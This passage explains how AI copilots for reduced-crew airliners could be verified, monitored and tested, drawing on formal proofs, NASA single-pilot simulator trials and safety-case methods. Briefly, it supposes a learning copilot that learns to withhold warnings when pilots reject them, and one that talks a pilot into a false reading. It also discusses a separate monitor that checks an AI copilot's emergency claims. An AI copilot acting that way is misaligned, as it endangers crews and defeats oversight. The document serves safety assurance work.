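Two of the five design errors involved the pilot's answers. A copilot that asks a question but has no rule for handling the reply is a poor crewmate, even if it reads its sensors well. The missing sensor check is also serious. If GPS and lidar were both wrong, the pilot could agree to stop using GPS and the copilot might switch to lidar without checking it. The proof about the team was correct, but it relied on the contract's requirement that the replacement sensor be reliable, which the program did not enforce.

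The translation errors produced misleading proofs. The researchers noticed the wrongly declared variables because the model checker proved some properties immediately. In one case, a bad declaration for the air brake led it to "prove" properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by including a few statements they know to be false. If the model checker proves any of them, the model contains an error.

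The researchers developed the contracts and the program in parallel, so some requirements had no exact equivalent in the code. For example, the contract refers to a recommended sensor, but the program had no such concept. They instead checked that the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees, which was the closest match they could write. They recommend that future projects build the program from the contracts and keep the two consistent.

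Communication delays also meant that the copilot sometimes repeated a command because the previous one had not yet taken effect. The researchers fixed this by storing a copy of each command until the aircraft had responded. Larwood and colleagues note that people and machines can also work at very different speeds. A copilot that repeats a question several times a second while the pilot is thinking would have a similar fault.

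### A pilot who does not answer

In the 2021 model, the pilot responds to every warning on the next time step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing responses to future work. These cases are central for a reduced crew, since the pilot may be asleep, overloaded or ill.

Under the existing contracts, the copilot changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so silence has the same effect as "disagree" and the bad sensor stays in use. But some of the proofs no longer apply. The pilot's silence violates the property that the pilot responds to alerts. After a moment, the property about unreliable sensors also fails, because the bad sensor is still in use even though a reliable alternative was available and the pilot never rejected the warning.

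Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project team later used a fault-analysis tool to study cases such as a delayed response from the pilot. With this kind of tool, engineers add a fault to the model and check which properties still hold. This can reveal that a property depends on the pilot answering promptly, but the designers still have to decide what the copilot should do when the answer is late or never comes.

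The researchers could have the copilot switch to the recommended sensor if the pilot doesn't respond within, say, ten seconds, announce the change, and let the pilot reverse it. The aircraft would then no longer stay on a bad sensor because the pilot was unconscious, and a busy pilot could still object later. But the researchers would have to rewrite the copilot's contract, which currently allows a change only with the pilot's agreement. They would also need a new property for cases where the copilot's recommendation is wrong and the pilot is too busy to say so.

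Other omissions may be harder to notice. If the designers leave a dangerous situation out of a model, proofs about the model don't cover it. Neogi and colleagues describe STPA+, which researchers at Iowa State University developed to address this weakness. Analysts using it look for missing or badly defined safety rules, controllers and assumptions before anyone attempts a proof. Combining the methods this way is sensible, since analysts using STPA could ask what happens if a pilot is silent, and a model checker could then test the answer.

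But no analysis will identify every hazard. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction and had to work out a response themselves. Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, call for research into whether people can still do this when they share the work with machines in new ways.

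The AHMIIAS team also built a version of its copilot that used rewards based on a pilot's responses to learn how much sensors should disagree before it warned that pilot. Davis reports that the team proved each of the copilot's requirements again for this version. That is an achievement for a system that changes with use, although learning one warning threshold is much simpler than learning to fly.

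Neogi and colleagues report that the copilot's preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. Different starting values could lead to different final thresholds, and there was no firm rule for when to stop training. The copilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight.

In those trials the pilot's responses came from a script. A real pilot might reject warnings because they are wrong or inconvenient, or because the pilot is busy landing. If the copilot treats all three as a preference for fewer warnings, it could learn to stay quiet when the pilot most needs a warning.

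## Testing the crew of pilot and machine

A proof about a pilot and a copilot holds only if the pilot behaves as the model assumes, so developers have to check that assumption with real people. They also have to find out how the machine behaves in conditions nobody thought to model. Tests and simulations can do much of both, but there will never be enough test hours for the rarest and worst failures, so developers also need other evidence.

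### Why test hours are not enough

Rushby's survival formula lets us calculate how much testing adds. In shorter notation, the chance of surviving *n* hours without a failure is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that the system has no faults and *q* is the hourly failure rate of a faulty one.

Suppose developers have studied an AI copilot's design closely enough to be 90 per cent confident that it has no faults, and a faulty one would fail about once in a million hours. The chance that it gets through a million flight hours is then

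$$0.9 + 0.1 \times (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.37 \approx 0.94$$

If the developers test the copilot for 100,000 hours and nothing goes wrong, their confidence that it is fault-free rises only from 90 per cent to about 91, because a copilot with this fault would pass the same test about nine times in ten. A million hours without a failure would raise it to 96 per cent. Most of their confidence came from studying the design, and they can't study a learned network that way.

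Rushby describes how a manufacturer can build confidence in a new aircraft type in stages. If *p* is above 0.9, the second term stays well above zero as long as the failure-free hours already flown are more than a tenth of the total. Justifying a billion hours all at once would take 100 million failure-free hours, but a new type enters service with only a few aircraft. Twenty aircraft flying 250 hours a month would log 30,000 hours in six months, and 100,000 hours of tests are plenty to cover that. Those six months then count towards the next six, when there are more aircraft. If a failure occurs, the regulator can ground the fleet until the manufacturer has fixed the fault, as happened with the Boeing 787.

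This works better for failures that could happen on any flight than for the emergencies in which an AI copilot matters most. If an emergency occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a test programme of that length will include one on average, and more than a third of such programmes will include none. Thousands of uneventful hours in cruise provide almost no evidence of how the copilot would handle that emergency.

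Updates also complicate testing. Alves and colleagues note that engineers usually have to validate the whole system again after changing software in service. If a copilot kept learning, each change would produce a system that nobody had tested.

### A monitor for the whole aircraft

The safe-flight monitor that Alves and colleagues propose is meant to provide some of the missing confidence. Ordinary monitors check one function against its own requirements. A fuel-system monitor, for instance, checks that the system's outputs make sense given its inputs. A learned copilot may have no written requirements to check it against, and the pilot can make mistakes too. The safe-flight monitor would therefore compare the state of the aircraft and its surroundings with rules of safe flight, regardless of how the pilot or copilot reached a decision.

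For example, a copilot needs fairly complex logic to decide when to raise the landing gear, but the monitor might need only a rule that the gear should be up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in an emergency. Engineers can write such a rule down, read it and check the program against it.

Alves and colleagues would take the rules from sources such as the FAA's handbooks and manuals. Some rules would apply to all aircraft, and regulators or international bodies could maintain them. Others would be specific to the aircraft type. The rules have to meet two conditions: hardly any good flight should break one, and every unsafe flight should break at least one. Engineers could test the first condition by running the monitor on recordings of ordinary flights. The second is much harder, because they would have to think of every way a flight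 can become unsafe, and even a perfectly programmed monitor will miss a danger that its rules leave out.

The monitor also has to identify correctly what the aircraft is doing. Alves and colleagues mention speculation about Emirates Flight 521, which crashed during an aborted landing in 2016. One system may have treated the aircraft as airborne and allowed the gear to retract, while another treated it as on the ground and blocked the go-around mode. A monitor that made either mistake would apply the wrong rules.

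For these reasons, Alves and colleagues want the monitor to be physically separate from the rest of the automation and built differently. Rushby leaves open whether it could share the aircraft's sensors and interpret their data independently. Sharing sensors would be cheaper, but if the copilot and the monitor both relied on a false airspeed, the monitor might miss the error.

### What the monitor has to achieve

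A monitor can fail by missing an unsafe state or by raising a false alarm. Alves and colleagues combine the two in a limit on the risk per unit of time:

$$\text{risk} \le c_1 \times F_A \times P_{M1} + c_2 \times P_{M2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c*<sub>1</sub> | The cost of an unsafe state that the monitor misses |
| *F*<sub>A</sub> | The probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and AI copilot, gets into an unsafe state |
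| *P*<sub>M1</sub> | The probability that the monitor misses it |
| *c*<sub>2</sub> | The cost of a false alarm |
| *P*<sub>M2</sub> | The probability of a false alarm |

A missed unsafe state could destroy the aircraft, so *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>M1</sub> has to be about one in a billion per hour. Alves and colleagues suggest that the monitor should miss at most one unsafe state in ten, though they admit this number is arbitrary. The rest of the aircraft, including the pilot and copilot, may then enter an unsafe state at most once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the rate set by the overall target.

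In Littlewood and Rushby's theory, the two probabilities can be multiplied because the one for the monitor is the chance that it has any faults at all. A failure rate of one in ten could not safely be used in the same way, because the monitor and the copilot might find the same situations difficult and fail in exactly the same cases. A faultless monitor misses nothing its rules cover, so engineers who are 90 per cent confident that it is faultless can use 0.1 for *P*<sub>M1</sub>, even if they assume that a faulty one would miss everything.

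There is a nine-in-ten chance that the monitor has no faults, and a one-in-ten chance that every aircraft of the type carries the same faulty one. A passenger might care that this differs from a monitor that misses one danger in ten on every aircraft, but that average does not show the difference.

Alves and colleagues would allow one false alarm per aircraft per year, which they say "requires roughly *P*<sub>M2</sub> ≤ 10<sup>−4</sup>". They do not say whether they are counting clock hours or flight hours. The figure fits clock hours, since a year has 8,760 hours and 1/8,760 is 1.14 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, one false alarm a year is 3.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per flight hour. If they meant flight hours, 10<sup>−4</sup> would allow that aircraft only one false alarm every three years or so.

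The difference matters because the target of one in a billion is per flight hour, and the two terms must have the same unit to be added. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be one lost aircraft. The first term is then 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour. With one false alarm a year, the second term stays below that only if fewer than one false alarm in about 330,000 leads to a crash. A pilot who responds to a false alarm by abandoning a good approach, or who wakes up and takes over in a hurry, will usually be fine, but keeping crashes that rare is a much stricter requirement.

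False alarms would also far outnumber the worst real ones. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would have about three false alarms a day, while the unsafe states that *F*<sub>A</sub> allows would occur about once in 33 years. The monitor would also raise real alarms about many lesser problems. Still, most pilots would never see it save an aircraft, and they might learn to override it. Alves and colleagues argue that, because of this danger, designers should treat a false alarm as harmful even if the pilot can cancel it. They call it demanding to keep both misses and false alarms rare, because a more cautious monitor will probably raise more false alarms.

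Developers can measure the monitor's false-alarm rate. About 30,000 hours without a false alarm would give them 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours. Airlines could collect those hours on today's two-pilot flights, with the monitor recording its alarms but not displaying them. Misses are much harder to measure because real unsafe states are so rare, so engineers would have to look for them by introducing faults in a simulator and scrutinising the rules.

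### Catching an emergency mode entered by mistake

Alves and colleagues expect the monitor to catch automation that enters a never-give-up mode when it shouldn't. This is difficult because their landing-gear rule ends with "except in emergencies", and many other rules would need the same exception. If the monitor relies on the AI copilot to report emergencies, a false report will switch off the rules that would have exposed the mistake.

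The monitor therefore needs its own evidence that the emergency is real. Before it accepts that the copilot is steering with the engines because the controls have failed, it should check the hydraulic pressure and whether the control surfaces still move. Before it accepts that the airspeed data are lost, it should compare the probes itself. Each emergency would need its own test, written in advance. The exception should cover only the rules that the emergency affects, so the monitor should still check the terrain when the airspeed data are lost.

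Evidence about the pilot is harder to get. On the King Air that landed itself near Denver in 2025, the cabin did lose pressure, but the pilots were conscious. A monitor could have checked for signs of consciousness, such as someone pressing a microphone switch. The absence of such signs would prove little, because a healthy pilot may also sit still and say nothing.

An unforeseen emergency is the hardest case because nobody will have written a test for it. The monitor could compare the aircraft's response to the controls with the expected response, and accept that there is an emergency only if the two clearly differ. It would detect some unusual kinds of damage but also reject some real emergencies, so a pilot would have to be available to overrule it.

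### What happened when NASA took a pilot away

Researchers have to put pilots in a simulator to find out how well a person and a machine work together, because no rule in a monitor can establish this. In 2012, NASA began a three-year study of single-pilot airline flight, which Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* describes as a mix of workshops, analyses and simulations. NASA later ran a larger experiment with the FAA to measure what the second pilot contributes today. Werfelman's *Cutting Back?* (2018) summarises the 2017 report on that experiment by Randall Bailey and colleagues.

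Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque over two days. They flew in three arrangements: with two pilots, with one pilot while the other rested at first, and with one pilot alone. The resting pilot wore a device that blocked cockpit sights and sounds. The researchers introduced six kinds of trouble, including unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and a runaway rudder trim.

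On normal flights, the pilots rated safety as acceptable or nearly so with two pilots aboard, even if one was resting, but as unacceptable when they flew alone. When something failed, they rated safety as unacceptable whether one pilot was resting or flying alone. Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload during failures, and they dropped tasks and left out steps. Two-pilot crews also made errors, but they used checklists more consistently and accurately.

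Two papers describe individual failures, each with six runs per arrangement. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, a leak disabled one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems and one of its two autopilots. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, both generators failed in bad weather, leaving the pilots with no autopilot and a battery guaranteed to last only 30 minutes.

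| Number of runs, out of six | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: pilot lost track of a descent | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hydraulic leak: crew missed a checklist item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Generators: cabin lost pressure | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Generators: aircraft ran off the side of the runway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the pilots who handled a hydraulic leak alone was a first officer whose autopilot disconnected. He silenced the warning and turned to the checklists. The aircraft was well trimmed and stayed on its route, then began to descend when the automation reduced thrust at the programmed point. He was neither flying by hand nor following the aircraft's guidance, and it lost 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes. He engaged the second autopilot only when he read in the checklist that it was available. There was an authority gap even though the aircraft had a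 working autopilot. An AI copilot that kept flying until the pilot accepted the task would have closed the gap at once.

The other was a captain who meant to hold his altitude while he dealt with the leak, but selected the wrong mode. He lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed, and then blamed the wrong setting. He needed somebody to ask whether he meant to descend. Keeping the autopilot on would not have helped, because it was following the mode he had selected.

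The runs with a resting pilot show how much depends on the handover. Two-pilot crews started the right checklist for the leak after about 0.9 minutes on average, while crews in the other two arrangements took around three. When one pilot was resting, most of the extra time came from the two minutes the researchers made that pilot wait before returning. Only one of the six pilots left at the controls started the checklist during that wait. In another crew, the first officer did not tell the returning captain where to begin in the checklist, and the captain skipped two items, including turning off an overheating pump that could have started a fire.

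After the generator failure, crews with a resting pilot began the checklist almost four minutes later than two-pilot crews. When the failure left an autopilot working, the difference was about two minutes. By the time they approached the runway, the pilot who had been resting had worked with the other for more than 20 minutes, but their flying still varied more than that of crews who had been together from the start. With so few runs, the difference in how well they held the descent path was not statistically significant.

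Bailey and colleagues wrote that all the lone pilots landed safely, which is a generous description of one landing. After the generator failure, one pilot forgot the flaps, touched down at 200 knots and briefly ran off the side of the runway. That speed was about 60 knots above the normal reference speed and faster than the tyres are designed for. Even six perfect landings out of six would be compatible with a crash rate as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

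The tests used an ordinary cockpit with no AI copilot, so they measured what a crew loses without a second pilot, but not how much of that loss an AI copilot could make up. None of the crews managed the cabin pressure effectively after the generators failed, because the main checklist did not cover it and the pilots did not know how to restore it. An AI copilot that understood the pressurisation system might have done better than two people, provided that it still had electrical power.

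### Keeping the autopilot on after a fault

In a smaller experiment, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, compared ways for a person and an autopilot to share control after a fault. Their idea was to watch how much reserve the controls have left. If *u* is the current command to a control surface and *u*<sub>max</sub> is its limit, the remaining reserve is

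$$c = 1 - \frac{|u|}{u_{\max}}$$

At *c* = 0 the surface has reached its limit. An autopilot compensating for a fault may use up this reserve without the pilot noticing, as the autopilot on Comair 3272 did when ice built up on the plane's wings.

In the first design, an alarm told the person to take over with a joystick. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried it with a severe fault. The alarm came at once, after 1.1 seconds, when a model of pilot behaviour based on the reserve predicted that a pilot would notice the fault, or after 5.5 seconds.

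| Who flew after the severe fault | Average error in following the intended path |
|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | 478 |
| Person, alarm at once | 354 |
| Person, alarm after 1.1 seconds | 348 |
| Person, alarm after 5.5 seconds | 383 |

People did better than the autopilot, but it was a simple one with fixed settings. The difference between an immediate alarm and one after 1.1 seconds is too small to mean much. Eraslan and colleagues also measured how smooth the transfer was by comparing errors in the ten seconds before the fault with those in the ten seconds after it. Transfers with the late alarm scored worst, but by the time people responded, the autopilot had been flying poorly for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault. The score therefore reflects the autopilot's flying more than the handover. With a milder fault and only three participants, the alarm's timing made no clear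 difference to smoothness.

The second design is closer to "never give up". The autopilot stayed on throughout, and the person used a lever to set how strongly it avoided the limits of the controls. Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 whose controls lost most of their effect in two successive faults. The person and autopilot together followed the intended path better than three autopilots flying alone, and kept more control in reserve. Two of those three autopilots failed to cope with the second fault.

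The comparison favours the human, though. One autopilot had the same kind of setting as the lever, but the researchers fixed it at 50, while the lever only went from 1 to 20. The autopilot also received an estimate of the fault's severity. The design has the pilot provide this estimate, but in the experiment the software did. To find out how a less aware pilot would have done, the researchers recalculated the runs without the estimate, so nobody flew under those conditions.

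Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step. They used a laptop and an ordinary joystick, the participants had trained on similar faults, and a sound announced each fault. Still, the second design is a useful alternative to disconnecting or carrying on alone, because the autopilot keeps the task it does well and gets help with the part it can't assess. The design would need a safe default for the lever, because a sleeping pilot can't move it.

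### Examining a machine as if it were a pilot

Before a crew test, examiners would want to know whether the AI copilot is competent by itself. Alves and colleagues suggest testing it much as an airline tests a new pilot, in normal and abnormal situations, including some the manual doesn't cover. They think a pass or fail usually isn't enough, and that examiners should also record how quickly and accurately the system acted, whether it stayed within the aircraft's limits, and whether a different action would have prevented any damage. Examiners can then compare its results with those of human pilots in the same simulator.

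Air traffic control researchers have already tried something like this. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) assesses AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator curriculum that trainee controllers have to pass, and involves expert instructors in the assessment. The advantage is that this standard already exists and was not designed to suit the machine. An AI copilot could likewise take an airline's simulator check.

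It should not be the only test. An examiner who sees a pilot handle four emergencies well can reasonably expect the pilot to handle a fifth sensibly, because people who pass tend to share a general understanding of flying. That inference is much weaker for a learned system, so the examiner would have to use many more emergencies and keep some secret from the developers.

*ATCion* (2026) tests part of the crew's job. Its 12 pilots flew a simulated light aircraft while the cockpit displayed controllers' messages as icons, as text or not at all. The system addresses a common cause of informational disconnects, though it does not act as a copilot. Half of the pilots had fewer than about 90 hours in command, so the results may not apply to airline captains. Neither this study nor AeroCopilotBench, whose simulated pilot never interrupts, can show what happens when an experienced captain and an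 AI copilot disagree.

### What a crew test has to vary

Alves and colleagues list the conditions that should vary between simulation runs while the basic scenario stays the same. They include the aircraft's state, the pilot's health, the time available, and what the pilot and the system each believe and expect of the other. Four of these conditions matter especially for a crew of one pilot and a machine.

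Workload is the easiest test condition to change. Researchers can add radio calls, weather or a second fault until the pilot starts to drop tasks, then see whether the copilot takes them over and whether the pilot notices.

Trust takes time to build, so one group of pilots could fly for several days with a copilot that is always right, and another group with one that raises false alarms. Both groups should then face one case in which the copilot is wrong and another in which it is right but surprising. A test in which the copilot always gives good advice would reward pilots for obeying it, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many would obey bad advice too.

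To study mistaken beliefs, researchers have to induce them. They could freeze the pilot's attitude indicator at night, as happened on Air India 855, and see whether the copilot can correct the pilot in time. In other runs, they should give the copilot the false reading. If the copilot persuades the pilot in both cases, it is not safe.

The tests should include several kinds of pilot silence to show whether the copilot can tell a busy pilot from an unconscious one, since the two need different responses. The researchers could ask some pilots to ignore the copilot for a minute and others to answer late, or after the copilot has acted.

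Three levels each of workload, trust, belief and silence give 81 combinations. Six kinds of failure make 486, and six runs of each would take 2,916 simulator flights. NASA and the FAA had 18 runs for each failure. Researchers will have to choose which combinations to test, and Alves and colleagues point to programs that automatically search a simulator for combinations of faults that defeat the automation. Simulated pilots could take part in that search, and real crews could then fly the worst cases. But a simulated pilot makes only the mistakes that somebody has programmed, so researchers should choose some of the real flights at random.

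### Why surprise is hard to reproduce

Pilots in an experiment know that something will probably go wrong. The NASA researchers told the crews the purpose of the study, then had them fly the same route for two days while one system after another failed. By the second day, few were probably surprised. Pilots on a real flight may have gone years without a serious failure. In Casner's study of stalls and other emergencies, pilots did noticeably worse when the event was unexpected.

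Researchers can hide the purpose of a study and let pilots fly several uneventful hours before the failure. That helps, but it is expensive and works only once per crew, because pilots expect more emergencies after the first. A simulator also can't make pilots believe they are about to die, so it may reproduce the first jolt of a loud alarm better than several minutes of real fear.

*AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator with stations for both pilots and controllers, notes that safety-critical events are rare in public data from real flights. Researchers therefore have to invent scenarios with the help of experts, and still find it difficult to make those scenarios resemble real incidents.

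The larger obstacle is the number of crews needed. Under the safety model discussed earlier for lost airspeed, crews could fail to recover at most about once in 10,000 times. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 30,000 recoveries in a row. If each crew can be surprised only once, that means 30,000 crews. Rushby's formula doesn't help here, because it depends on a good chance that the system has no faults, and nobody would claim that of a pilot. Crew experiments are therefore much better at finding a bad design than at proving that a design is good. If three crews in ten misunderstand a handover, a test with a dozen crews will almost certainly reveal the problem.

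### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

No single test can establish that the crew is safe, so developers have to explain how different kinds of evidence together show that it is. They can do this with a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument in which a main claim, such as "the copilot can take over safely when the pilot is unavailable", is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Alves and colleagues recommend this for AI copilots because current software guidelines mostly list required activities without explaining why they make the software safe. Some of those activities no longer make sense for a learned system.

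An invented example for the handover of control might contain these parts:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot keeps flying until the pilot accepts control | Formal proofs and tests with introduced faults | A power failure stops the copilot |
| A pilot who accepts control knows what the aircraft is doing | Simulator runs with sleepy, busy and mistaken pilots | The pilots in the tests expected a failure |
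| The monitor catches a copilot that flies dangerously | Close study of the rules and trials on recorded flights | Both use the same faulty sensor |
| The copilot in service is the one that the developers tested | Records of software versions | The airline has installed an update |

Alves and colleagues separate the question of whether the evidence for each small claim is strong enough, which is a matter of judgement, from the question of whether the smaller claims together imply the top claim, which is a matter of logic. In the example, the smaller claims don't yet imply the top one, because none of them covers a pilot who never answers. A reviewer can see that from the left-hand column without knowing anything about neural networks.

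Alves and colleagues also want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it have looked for everything that could undermine it and can't think of any new fact that would change their minds. They recommend having others attack the case, because people naturally look for evidence that they are right.

A never-give-up mode can't meet the usual standard, since nobody can show that flying without airspeed data is safe. Alves and colleagues would let developers offer weaker evidence that the mode works, but would still require them to list every way they can think of for it to fail. To cover dangers that nobody has imagined, developers could claim that no other significant ones exist and state openly that the claim is unsupported. Alves and colleagues call the result ugly, but prefer a visible gap to a hidden one. This approach would also make the "getout" that Rushby worries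 about easier to spot, because regulators could see which claims had been held to the lower standard and ask why.

Alves and colleagues suggest a target of "at least as good as a human" for systems that work in unpredictable conditions, and would hold the conventional parts of the aircraft to today's standard or better. Nobody knows what the human standard is in numbers, because investigators count the accidents that pilots cause, but most of those that pilots prevent go unrecorded. Etherington and colleagues found little or no quantitative data on how often pilots prevent accidents. Airlines collect reports from crews who have dealt with failures, but the researchers could not publish them.
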